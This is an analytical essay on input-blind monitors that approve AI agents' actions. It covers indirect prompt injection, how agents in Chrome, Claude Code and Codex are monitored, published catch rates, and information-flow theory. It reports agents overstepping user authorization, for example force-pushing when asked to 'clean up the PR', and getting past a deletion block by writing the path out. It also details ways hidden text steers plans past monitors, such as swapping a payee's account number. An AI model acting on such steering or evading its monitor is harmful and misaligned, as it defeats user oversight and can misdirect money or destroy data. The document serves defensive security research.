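# Can an input-blind monitor catch plans shaped by text it never saw?

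## What is an input-blind monitor, and what is it protected from?

An input-blind monitor is a language model that approves or rejects the actions an AI agent proposes, without reading the web pages, emails and files that the agent has read. Developers use such monitors against attacks in which a stranger gets an agent to do something its user never asked for by writing text that the agent will come across. The monitor receives the user's request and the proposed actions, but it doesn't receive the stranger's text directly.

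### Agents and the text they read

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a web page or send money. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes the usual method. Developers give the model a special syntax for requesting a tool. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that syntax, extracts the tool's name and arguments (the values the tool needs, such as an account number), runs the tool, and puts the result into the model's next prompt. The model then produces its next output, and the process repeats.

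The model in this loop is the planner. It reads the user's request and the tool outputs, and proposes actions. A plan is one or more proposed actions, each made up of a tool name and its arguments.

Everything the planner reads goes into a single context memory. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as holding the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results, with separators between them but no difference in privilege. David C goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that a language model doesn't distinguish data from instructions at all, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the database engine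 always treat a user's input as data. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, where a deputy is a program that somebody with less authority can trick into using its authority for them.

An attacker can exploit this weakness through indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in content an agent will read in order to change what the agent does. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types straight into the model's input.) According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can influence which tool the model selects, which argument values it supplies, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

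Real attackers use the method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites hiding text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By October, another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at the user and the user's AI assistant at once, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

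### Why designers hide the text from the reviewer

One safeguard is a second model that reviews each plan before it runs. But if this reviewer reads everything the planner read, an attacker can use the same page to redirect the planner and convince the reviewer that the plan is fine. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) grant that a detector built on a language model makes attacks harder, because the attacker must deceive both models, but they don't think it can guarantee protection.

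How much a monitor gains from not seeing the input depends heavily on the reviewing model. Some of the clearest measurements come from academic peer review, where a model scores a paper whose author has an obvious motive to address the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 machine-learning papers twice, once as submitted and once with an added instruction hidden from human readers. Among papers a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised 71% to 8 or higher when Gemini-3-Flash was the reviewer, 67% with GPT-4o-mini, and under 2% with GPT-5.4.

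The comparison across models used one fixed instruction, and fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, so the GPT-5.4 figure does not show immunity. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for injections before the agent reads it. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped the benchmark's hand-written attack every time. When a second language model rewrote the attacks, learning only whether each attempt had worked, their success rate rose from zero to 28%.

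A reviewer that never receives the text does not have this problem, or at least not in this form. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a precedent in the telephone network. Voices and control signals once shared a line, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the phone. A new standard in the 1980s ended this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. In 2023, Willison proposed a similar separation for language models, in which a privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

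An input-blind monitor is a reviewer that doesn't see untrusted text. The planner it reviews still reads that text, because it often can't do its job otherwise. Google's Chrome has such a monitor, which Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". Anthropic's coding agent has one too, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes removing tool results from the monitor's input as the monitor's primary defence against injection.

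### Notation, and two requests

Write U for the user's request, X for the hidden text (the untrusted content that the planner reads and the monitor does not), P for the plan and V for the monitor's verdict. Then

P = π(U, X)

V = m(U, P)

where π stands for the planner and m for the monitor. X does not appear in the second line. Whatever influence X has on the verdict passes through P, and if two different hidden texts lead to the same plan, the monitor has no basis for treating them differently. Real models also have some randomness in them, but that opens no extra route from X to V.

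How much depends on X varies greatly with the request. Two examples, slightly adapted from *ARGUS* by Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), are "send 500 euros to this account", with the account number written out, and "pay my latest electricity bill".

| | "Send 500 euros to this account" | "Pay my latest electricity bill" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What U settles | the tool, the payee, the amount | the tool, and that there is one bill to pay |
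| What X supplies | nothing the payment needs | the payee and the amount |
| P, if all goes well | one transfer of 500 euros to the stated account | one transfer, with both values copied from the bill |
| What the monitor can check against U | every argument | the tool and the number of payments |

The electricity bill is a context-dependent task, meaning nobody can know the correct action without reading something outside the request. Such tasks are common because people delegate partly to avoid looking things up. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed could not handle them, because the user's prompt is their only standard for what the agent may do.

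Attacks also succeed more often on requests of this sort. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini as the planner and no defence, the hand-written attack succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request was fully specified. The rate was 63.9% when the request named the action but left some of the values to outside content, as in the electricity bill example, and 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside content as well (by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, say). These rates are for an old, weak model, and the same attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time overall against Claude-Haiku-4.5. The ordering seems to depend less on the model, and Gemini-2.5-Flash showed it too.

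Those rates measure the planner's behavior without a monitor. A monitor would have the most to check a plan against when the request is fully specified, because an injected payment then has to differ from something the user wrote. Attackers also succeed least often on these requests.

### The isolation claim and the detection claim

People who argue for input-blind monitors often conflate two claims. The isolation claim is that whoever wrote the hidden text cannot address the monitor, and the detection claim is that the monitor will detect when hidden text has changed the plan.

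Isolation depends only on the code that assembles the monitor's prompt, so an engineer can confirm it by reading that code. It holds regardless of how skilled the attacker is or how easily the monitor can be misled. The planner can still copy hidden text into an argument, such as the body of an email, and the monitor then receives the copy in P. Apart from such copying, the isolation claim is about as solid as security claims about language models get.

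The detection claim depends on what a model can infer from U and P, which the wiring doesn't determine. In Anthropic's example of a case where detection should succeed, a file instructs the agent to send secret configuration values to an outside address, and the agent tries to. The monitor doesn't need to see the file, because the upload conflicts with what the user wanted, whatever prompted it. But Anthropic concedes in the same post that an injection that hijacks the planner "has a chance of bypassing" the monitor too. It also concedes that the monitor loses information about provenance. For example, if the user never named a particular computing job, the monitor can't tell whether the planner looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

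The electricity bill shows how much the two claims can differ. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents for which a trusted planner fixes the list of actions before anyone reads outside content. In that setting, an injection succeeds either by getting the agent to issue a call that is not on the list or by corrupting a value that a listed call uses, and these look very different to a monitor.

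In an example from Weng and colleagues, an attacker tries to add an extra call to the plan by inserting a demand for a second transfer into a bill. A defence called ToolFilter, which lists the permitted tools from the user's request alone, let the second transfer through because it used the same money-sending tool as the bill payment. ToolFilter is a crude input-blind check. A monitor that also looked at the arguments would probably do better here, since the user asked to pay one bill and the plan contains payments to two accounts.

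Now suppose the attacker changes only the account number on the bill. The resulting plan is one payment of a plausible size to one account. It has the same form as the plan an unaltered bill would produce, and neither U nor P shows which account the electricity company owns. To catch the change, the monitor would need another input, such as a record of the company's real account. Better reasoning alone would not be enough. Letting the monitor read the bill might not help either, since the altered bill and the plan agree.

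Tests support this. Wang and colleagues ran several defences on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. Attacks that switch the tool almost never succeeded against Progent and MELON, two defences that act on the agent's tool calls. But neither did significantly better than no defence against attacks that alter a parameter. Wang and colleagues say this is because such defences check whether an action is allowed, but not the reasoning that led to it. An attacker can still alter a parameter even when the list of actions is fixed in advance. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add an action or change the recipient, but it can change the content of the email.

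Security researchers use the term noninterference for a system in which untrusted content has no influence. Dongol considers that too strong for agents, because a useful agent has to let untrusted content influence what it does. For example, an agent could not pay the electricity bill if it ignored the bill.

### Steering, and how to measure it

An altered account number can change a plan without containing an instruction, so "injection" is too narrow a term for what a monitor has to catch. The broader term is "steering", which means a change in the plan that hidden text causes and the text's author wants, whether or not the text contains an instruction. The change is the difference from the plan that an honest version of the same text would have produced.

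Another peer-review study suggests that text can sway an AI model without giving it instructions. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports an experiment on 100 papers in which AI reviewers were highly vulnerable to superficial rephrasing of the abstract, with no hidden instruction and no change to the science.

Filters that look for instructions do badly on text of this sort. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), researchers built a set of 8,400 professional-looking emails in matched versions that differed in one clause, which either asserted authority or was neutral. They tested whether two of Meta's injection classifiers could tell the versions apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. Both classifiers could read the full email, while an input-blind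 monitor would have only the resulting plan.

Text that can make the planner choose any one of a thousand plans gives its writer more control than text that can only make it choose between two. This control is usually measured in bits, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. Suppose the monitor would approve an 80-euro payment to any of eight accounts, and the hidden text determines which one the planner names. The text's writer then controls log₂ 8 = 3 bits of the plan, equivalent to answering three yes-or-no questions. If the request is "send 500 euros to this account" and the monitor requires an exact match, only one option remains, so the writer controls log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

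## What do the monitors in use see, and how much do they catch?

The monitors in Chrome and in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, are input-blind, while the one in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads untrusted text. Most of the evidence on how well input-blind monitors work comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic has published many catch rates and Google has published none.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

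Google announced the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, in December 2025. It runs after the planner has chosen an action. According to Parker, it receives only metadata about the action and checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the Critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try again or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

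Parker doesn't list the metadata fields, which determine how much the monitor can check. A monitor that sees only "click, on this shopping site" can check very little. It could check more if it also saw the button's label, but the website's owner wrote that label. Parker rules out "unfiltered" web content, so the monitor may still see some filtered content.

The Critic judges actions one at a time. Google pairs it with origin sets, which limit where the agent can act (an origin is roughly one website, identified by its address). For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. The planner can propose a new origin, but the gating function must approve it. Google keeps web content away from the gating function too, so a page that has hijacked the planner can't directly influence that decision. Google's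 first release tracked only the origins where the agent can both read and act.

Origin sets limit where stolen data can go, but they don't help with a false value on a site that the task needs. An agent that pays an electricity bill has to read the bill on some site, and that site will be in the set.

Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* in August that Google's Critic still analyses only an action's metadata and that it vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but he gave no figures. Parker mentions automated attacks that Google runs against Chrome to measure their success rate, but doesn't give the rate.

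### Claude Code's auto mode

A coding agent does much of its work through the shell, which runs typed commands and can do nearly anything the user's account can. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of these requests and tended to stop paying close attention. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a monitor approves or refuses these commands instead. Auto mode became the default on several paid plans in August. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

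The monitor mainly reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes outside the project. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without a check, because the user can inspect and undo edits later through version control.

For each of these, the monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results. It also removes the agent's own prose, including the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. The Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists some later changes. The monitor no longer sees read-only lookups such as file searches. It does see the user's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, and any notes that the user's own scripts attach to a result. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude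 Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the monitor.

Subagents complicate this. The planner can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works from instructions the planner writes. The monitor relies on the user's request U to decide what the agent may do, but inside the subagent the planner's instructions take the place of U. If hidden text has steered the planner, the resulting task looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore has the monitor judge the task before the subagent starts, while the monitor can still tell that the planner wrote it. The monitor also checks each of the subagent's actions and, when the subagent finishes, reviews the full history in case something the subagent read hijacked it midway. If this last review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the subagent's results but still passes them on.

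### Codex reads the tool outputs

OpenAI made the opposite choice about untrusted text. According to *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex monitor, the monitor receives a compact transcript and the exact action awaiting approval. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It omits the agent's hidden reasoning. The monitor can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

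A monitor like this could check that the planner copied an account number correctly from a bill, but the bill's author could then include text directed at the monitor.

| | Chrome's Critic | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | the stated goal | user messages | user messages |
| Proposed action | metadata only | the tool call, without the agent's description of it | the exact request |
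| Earlier tool calls | Google doesn't say | yes, except read-only lookups | the relevant ones |
| Tool outputs and web content | nothing unfiltered | no | yes |
| Agent's prose | Google doesn't say | no | visible updates only |
| Other context | Google doesn't say | CLAUDE.md, state of unsaved work, notes from the user's scripts | its own read-only checks |

Codex's monitor also reviews a smaller share of actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can reach, and the monitor only judges requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The monitor approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

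### Anthropic's first test

Auto mode's monitor works in two stages. In the first, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons step by step about the same input before making a final decision.

Anthropic tested this on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real sessions; 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorized; and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, many of them obfuscated.

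| | Real calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage only sees what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything new. It removed about 95% of the false alarms on real traffic, but it also wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the data theft that the first stage had caught. That seems a reasonable trade for a coding tool, where an 8.5% false alarm rate would interrupt people often.

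Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". That is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the monitor's prompt, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

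None of these sets measures what happens when someone writes hidden text to produce a plausible plan. In the overeager cases, the agent overstepped on its own initiative, and nobody chose its actions to look acceptable. The synthetic thefts resemble an attack, but sending secrets to an outside address conflicts with almost any coding request. The 5.7% is therefore a miss rate for thefts that are mostly easy to recognize, at least once the monitor has seen through the obfuscation. It doesn't give a miss rate for plans like the payment with an altered account number.

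A refusal doesn't end the session. The planner receives a notice that the monitor blocked the call, usually a fixed message with no explanation, and tries another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Any approved action resets the count of consecutive refusals, so the limit of 20 may matter more in a long session. Runs with no user present used to stop at these limits, but according to Anthropic's later documentation, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action.

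### What hiding the text gains and costs

Anthropic compared its choice of inputs with two alternatives. In one, the monitor also received the agent's prose and the tool results, and it did worse on the overeager actions. This is a little surprising, because those cases involved no attacker and the extra text presumably contained some useful facts. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing on the decision. The comparison added both kinds of text at once, so it doesn't show which one made the monitor worse. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the prose probably caused much of the decline.

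The other alternative showed the monitor only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either alternative.

The drawback is that the monitor can't tell where information came from, and by default it treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the monitor should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to someone else.

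Some of the product's newer rules exist because of this missing information. Since an update this year, the monitor has blocked certain bulk deletions when the command names its target with a variable whose value came from an earlier command's output, which the monitor doesn't receive. The agent can get past the block by writing out the path. The monitor can then check what the command would delete, although it still can't determine why the agent picked that path.

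The same problem affects facts about the outside world. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that if the agent looks up whether a repository is public, the monitor sees the lookup but not the answer. The monitor needs evidence it can read, such as a message in which the user says the repository is public.

### Why both companies add a detector that reads the text

Because the planner still reads the untrusted text, both Google and Anthropic run a separate detector on that text. Anthropic's detector scans tool results before they reach the planner. If something looks like a hijacking attempt, the detector adds a warning telling the planner to treat the content with suspicion and return to the user's request. Chrome's detector checks every page while the planner works and can stop actions that derive from a flagged page. Parker concedes that Chrome's detector can't flag everything that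 might influence the model.

Anthropic argues that the two layers compound, because an injection must get past the detector and then make the planner propose something that a monitor blind to the injection will judge safe and in line with the user's wishes. This is a good argument for text that contains an instruction and leads to an odd action, since each layer has something to detect. It is much weaker for the bill with the changed account number, which contains no instruction and doesn't lead to an action that looks odd.

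### The figures from August 2026

Anthropic's second round of results, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), first compares the monitor with people. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

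The testers weren't working on their own code, so they probably had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But the gap is so large that even careful developers seem unlikely to close it across hundreds of prompts. The study supports using auto mode to replace tired reviewers. It is less relevant to steering, because the researchers picked obviously dangerous commands. Even so, the monitor let 11% of them through.

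Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, reveals more about what the monitor lacks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether there is unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On other attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2% of what the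 old one had caught. Much of the gain seems to have come from facts that the monitor previously didn't have, which Anthropic could supply without showing it the tool results.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Willison, who worries more about injection than about accidental damage, wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

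We can learn very little about the monitor from this result. With auto mode switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who could practise on the newer models might do better. Auto mode includes the detector as well as the monitor, so we can't credit the monitor alone for even those two cases.

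Without safeguards, attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than against the other planner. They succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the machine and 5.83% of the time with a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced. The monitor that sees tool outputs and the one that doesn't were tested with different planner models, so their results don't show which monitor is better. Codex's full-access mode also removes the sandbox, so the monitor may not account for all of the drop from 19.03% to 5.83%.

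OpenAI's own tests look better. Trębacz and colleagues report that the monitor denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The injection figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, mostly because the monitor rated the remaining cases as not serious enough to block. They also found that attacks by people and by AI could mislead the monitor into approving commands the user hadn't approved.

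Companies that use auto mode are pleased with it, but their reports don't measure accuracy. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful. That may be right, but at the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's first test, a session of about 26 harmless calls would also have a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

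### When the command doesn't show the harm

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently tests cases where the danger lies in something the monitor can't see. It starts with a user who asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the standard command. The same request and command delete only the build files in one project but also delete the source code in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" deletes.

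Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks of this kind, in which the user asks the agent to run a tool and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the planner and GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own models. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% for the same planner with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, 275 of which contained injected instructions, the rates were 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. The runs without approval used a different agent program, so the size of the improvement is uncertain in both cases.

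Unlike in the electricity bill case, the hidden content in these tasks doesn't have to change the plan, because it changes what the plan does. The monitor still can't distinguish the safe version from the dangerous one, since U and P are identical in both.

Wu and colleagues then varied what an approver they built could read. When it could read only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 52.0% of their safe counterparts. Adding the full dialogue, including shortened tool outputs, cut harm to 17.6%, but mostly by making the approver more likely to block any task, and wrongful blocks rose to 61.8%.

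Wu and colleagues got far better results by first running each command in a sandbox and giving the approver a short report of which files it changed and what it tried to contact. With only the command and this report, and none of the dialogue, harm fell to 1.0% with no wrongful blocks. So an approver can do very well without reading the conversation if it has information about what the action will do.

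The harm in these tests was always a deleted or overwritten file, which a report of this kind shows clearly. Payments and emails are harder to check this way because their effects leave the sandbox and nobody can undo them. A trial run of the electricity payment would show only that money goes to the account named in the plan.

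## Does hiding the text remove its influence on the verdict?

Hiding the text stops it from influencing the verdict directly, but the text can still influence the verdict by changing the plan. From the 1970s onward, security researchers developed most of the theory that makes this precise, largely for military computers that held secrets.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition of noninterference, which means that one party in a system has no influence on another. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the paper, explains it with two groups of users who share a computer. The first group doesn't interfere with the second if the second group would see the same outputs when the first group's commands are deleted from the full list and the rest are run. According to SRI, the research institute where the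 theory began, noninterference became a formal basis for military security policies.

Those policies were about secrets. Researchers called secret data "high" and public data "low", and Mullins describes the forbidden flow as generally from high to low. Most research on covert channels (routes that a system's designers never intended to carry information) is therefore about how secrets might get out.

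With an input-blind monitor, the worry is the opposite, that a stranger's influence will get in. The same definition still works, because it only compares outputs when an input changes. Denning (1976) defined information flow just as broadly, as occurring whenever one piece of information affects the value of another. For the monitor, noninterference would mean that, with the user's request U fixed, replacing the hidden text X with any other text doesn't change the probability of approval.

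### Sabotage instead of secrecy

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force, sets out the rules for this second direction. It gives every program and file an integrity level, which is roughly how much harm somebody could do by tampering with it. It also separates direct sabotage, such as overwriting a file, from indirect sabotage, in which an attacker supplies bad data that a trusted program then uses. Biba's example of indirect sabotage is poison in somebody's food. Indirect prompt injection is also indirect sabotage, because the attacker never touches the user's bank account and only writes something that the planner will read.

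Biba proposed several policies, and three of them correspond closely to choices that designers of agents face today:

| Policy | What a program may read | What happens to an agent asked to pay a bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict integrity | only data at least as trustworthy as itself | it can't read the bill |
| Low-water mark | anything, but its own level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read | it can read the bill, but then can't pay |
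| Ring | anything, with no change of level | it can read the bill and pay, and has to check for itself what it read |

Biba called strict integrity the "dual" of the secrecy rules. He admitted that the low-water mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs until it is restarted. The ring policy is the most practical of the three but gives the weakest protection against indirect sabotage. An agent with an input-blind monitor resembles the ring policy, because the planner can read anything without losing its power to act, though the monitor takes over some of the checking.

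Secrets and sabotage aren't perfectly symmetric. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's report, points out that a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. The overeager actions in Anthropic's tests were of the second kind. Noninterference would rule out steering, but an unsteered planner could still make a bad payment.

### How much the verdict can depend on the text

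If U is fixed and X is drawn at random from the texts the planner might come across, the mutual information I(X; V) is the average number of bits by which learning the verdict V reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero exactly when the verdict has the same probabilities for every such text.

The chain rule of information theory splits what the plan P and the verdict together reveal about X in two ways:

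I(X; P, V) = I(X; P) + I(X; V | P)

I(X; P, V) = I(X; V) + I(X; P | V)

The bar means "for somebody who already knows". So I(X; V | P) is what the verdict adds about the text for somebody who has already seen the plan. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(X; V) = I(X; P) + I(X; V | P) − I(X; P | V)

The middle term on the right is the direct path. If the monitor reads the text, this term can be positive, because the text can persuade the monitor to approve a plan it would otherwise have rejected. An input-blind monitor computes V from U, P and its own randomness. U is fixed and the randomness has nothing to do with X, so the middle term is zero. The last term can't be negative, which leaves

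I(X; V) ≤ I(X; P)

Hiding the text from the monitor removes its direct influence on the verdict, however persuasive the text is, but the text can still influence the verdict through the plan. By the data-processing inequality, the verdict can then carry no more information about the text than the plan does.

The argument holds only if the monitor receives nothing else that depends on the hidden text. Claude Code's monitor also receives a report on unsaved work and notes from the user's scripts, and either could depend on that text. Finding every route by which the text could reach the monitor is a form of what Butler Lampson called the confinement problem in 1973.

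A second limit is that a yes-or-no verdict can carry at most one bit, so a hundred verdicts in a session carry at most a hundred bits in total. But an approved plan runs in full, so all the detail that the hidden text put into it reaches the bank.

Take the electricity bill again, and suppose that any of eight account numbers might be on it, with equal probability. The planner copies the number into the plan, so the plan carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the bill. How much of that gets through depends on which accounts the monitor accepts:

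| Accounts the monitor accepts | Bits about the bill in the verdict | Bits about the bill in the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all eight | 0 | 3 |
| four of them | 1 | 2 |
| only the company's real account | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the verdict satisfies noninterference, but the monitor is useless because whoever writes the bill decides who gets paid. In the third row, the verdict depends on the hidden text, as it should, because a monitor that catches altered bills has to give a different verdict when somebody alters the bill. Zero influence on the verdict is therefore the wrong goal for a monitor that is supposed to detect anything. A designer should want the text to influence the verdict only through the plan, and the monitor to accept few harmful plans.

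The inequality also limits the monitor, which can't learn more about the hidden text than the plan reveals.

### Planning first or reading first

The inequality is more useful when I(X; P) is smaller, and I(X; P) depends heavily on the order in which an agent works. Usually the planner reads the text before it chooses a plan, so P = π(U, X) and the text can influence every part of the plan.

Willison's dual-LLM pattern reverses the order, so planning comes first. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a privileged model that writes the plan without seeing untrusted data and a quarantined model that can only return values to that plan. To pay the electricity bill, the privileged model would write a short program that opens the latest bill, asks the quarantined model for the account number and the amount, and makes one transfer. The software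 opens the bill only after the program has been written.

Write A for that program and W for the values that the quarantined model extracts. Then

A = α(U)

W = β(A, X)

X doesn't appear in the first line, so I(X; A) = 0 and noninterference holds for the choice of actions. A stranger who writes on the bill can't add a second transfer, however the text is worded. But W can still depend on X, because the stranger can change the account number and the program will copy it into the transfer.

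Even when the program is fixed, untrusted text can determine which actions the agent takes. Garby and colleagues saw this when they ran CaMeL, a dual-LLM defence, with its policy checks switched off. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. The file had no influence on how the loop was written, but it determined which tools the loop called, and two attacks succeeded this way. A program with a condition in it, such as "pay the bill if it is overdue", also lets the text determine what the agent does, but with fewer options. So noninterference covers the program that the planner writes, but it extends to the choice of tools only where the program doesn't let untrusted values determine that choice.

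Some requests require an agent to take its actions from text it reads. If a user tells an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the agent can't make a useful plan before reading the list.

An agent that reads before it plans is subject to Biba's low-water mark rule. Garby and colleagues built a system in which every value carries a label recording whether anything untrusted has influenced it. Conversations with a model are labelled too, and once an untrusted message enters one, everything the model writes there afterwards is untrusted. A payment tool that requires trusted arguments will therefore reject every call from an ordinary tool-calling agent that has read anything untrusted. For the calls to be accepted, either the planner has to plan before it reads, or somebody has to declare the plan trusted afterwards.

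### Approval as endorsement

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Approving a plan shaped by hidden text is endorsement in this sense, because the agent then carries out the plan as though the user had asked for it.

The closest formal match is "checked endorsement", from *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011). A program tests an untrusted value and, if the value passes, treats it as trusted from then on. One of the paper's examples is a website that accepts a new password from anyone who can supply the old one.

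Askarov and Myers allow the test to read the value under review, but require everything else it reads to be trusted. They reject a program that endorses a value u after checking that it equals a second value u′, because the attacker also controls u′ and can make the test pass at will.

An input-blind monitor m(U, P) meets this condition because it reads only the user's request and the plan, and the plan is the value under review. A monitor that also reads the web page doesn't meet it, because the page corresponds to u′. This seems to me the best theoretical argument for Google and Anthropic's choice, and it counts against OpenAI's choice for Codex.

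Askarov and Myers define security by how much control an attacker has over the release of secrets. Their definition excludes any pair of attacks that submit different values for endorsement when at least one of the values passes, so it assumes that the attacker may pick any value that passes the test. The honest bill and the altered one differ in this way, so the definition doesn't help, and the protection depends entirely on how good the test is. A computer can check exactly whether an old password is correct, but deciding whether a payment is what the user wanted takes judgement.

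*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a stricter standard, originally for declassification, which is the deliberate release of a secret. Under this standard, as *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) explains it, an attacker who interferes with a program should learn no more than one who only watches. A program that publishes the product of an untrusted number and a secret number breaks this rule, because the attacker can set the untrusted number to 1 and read the secret, or set it to 0 and hide the secret from everyone.

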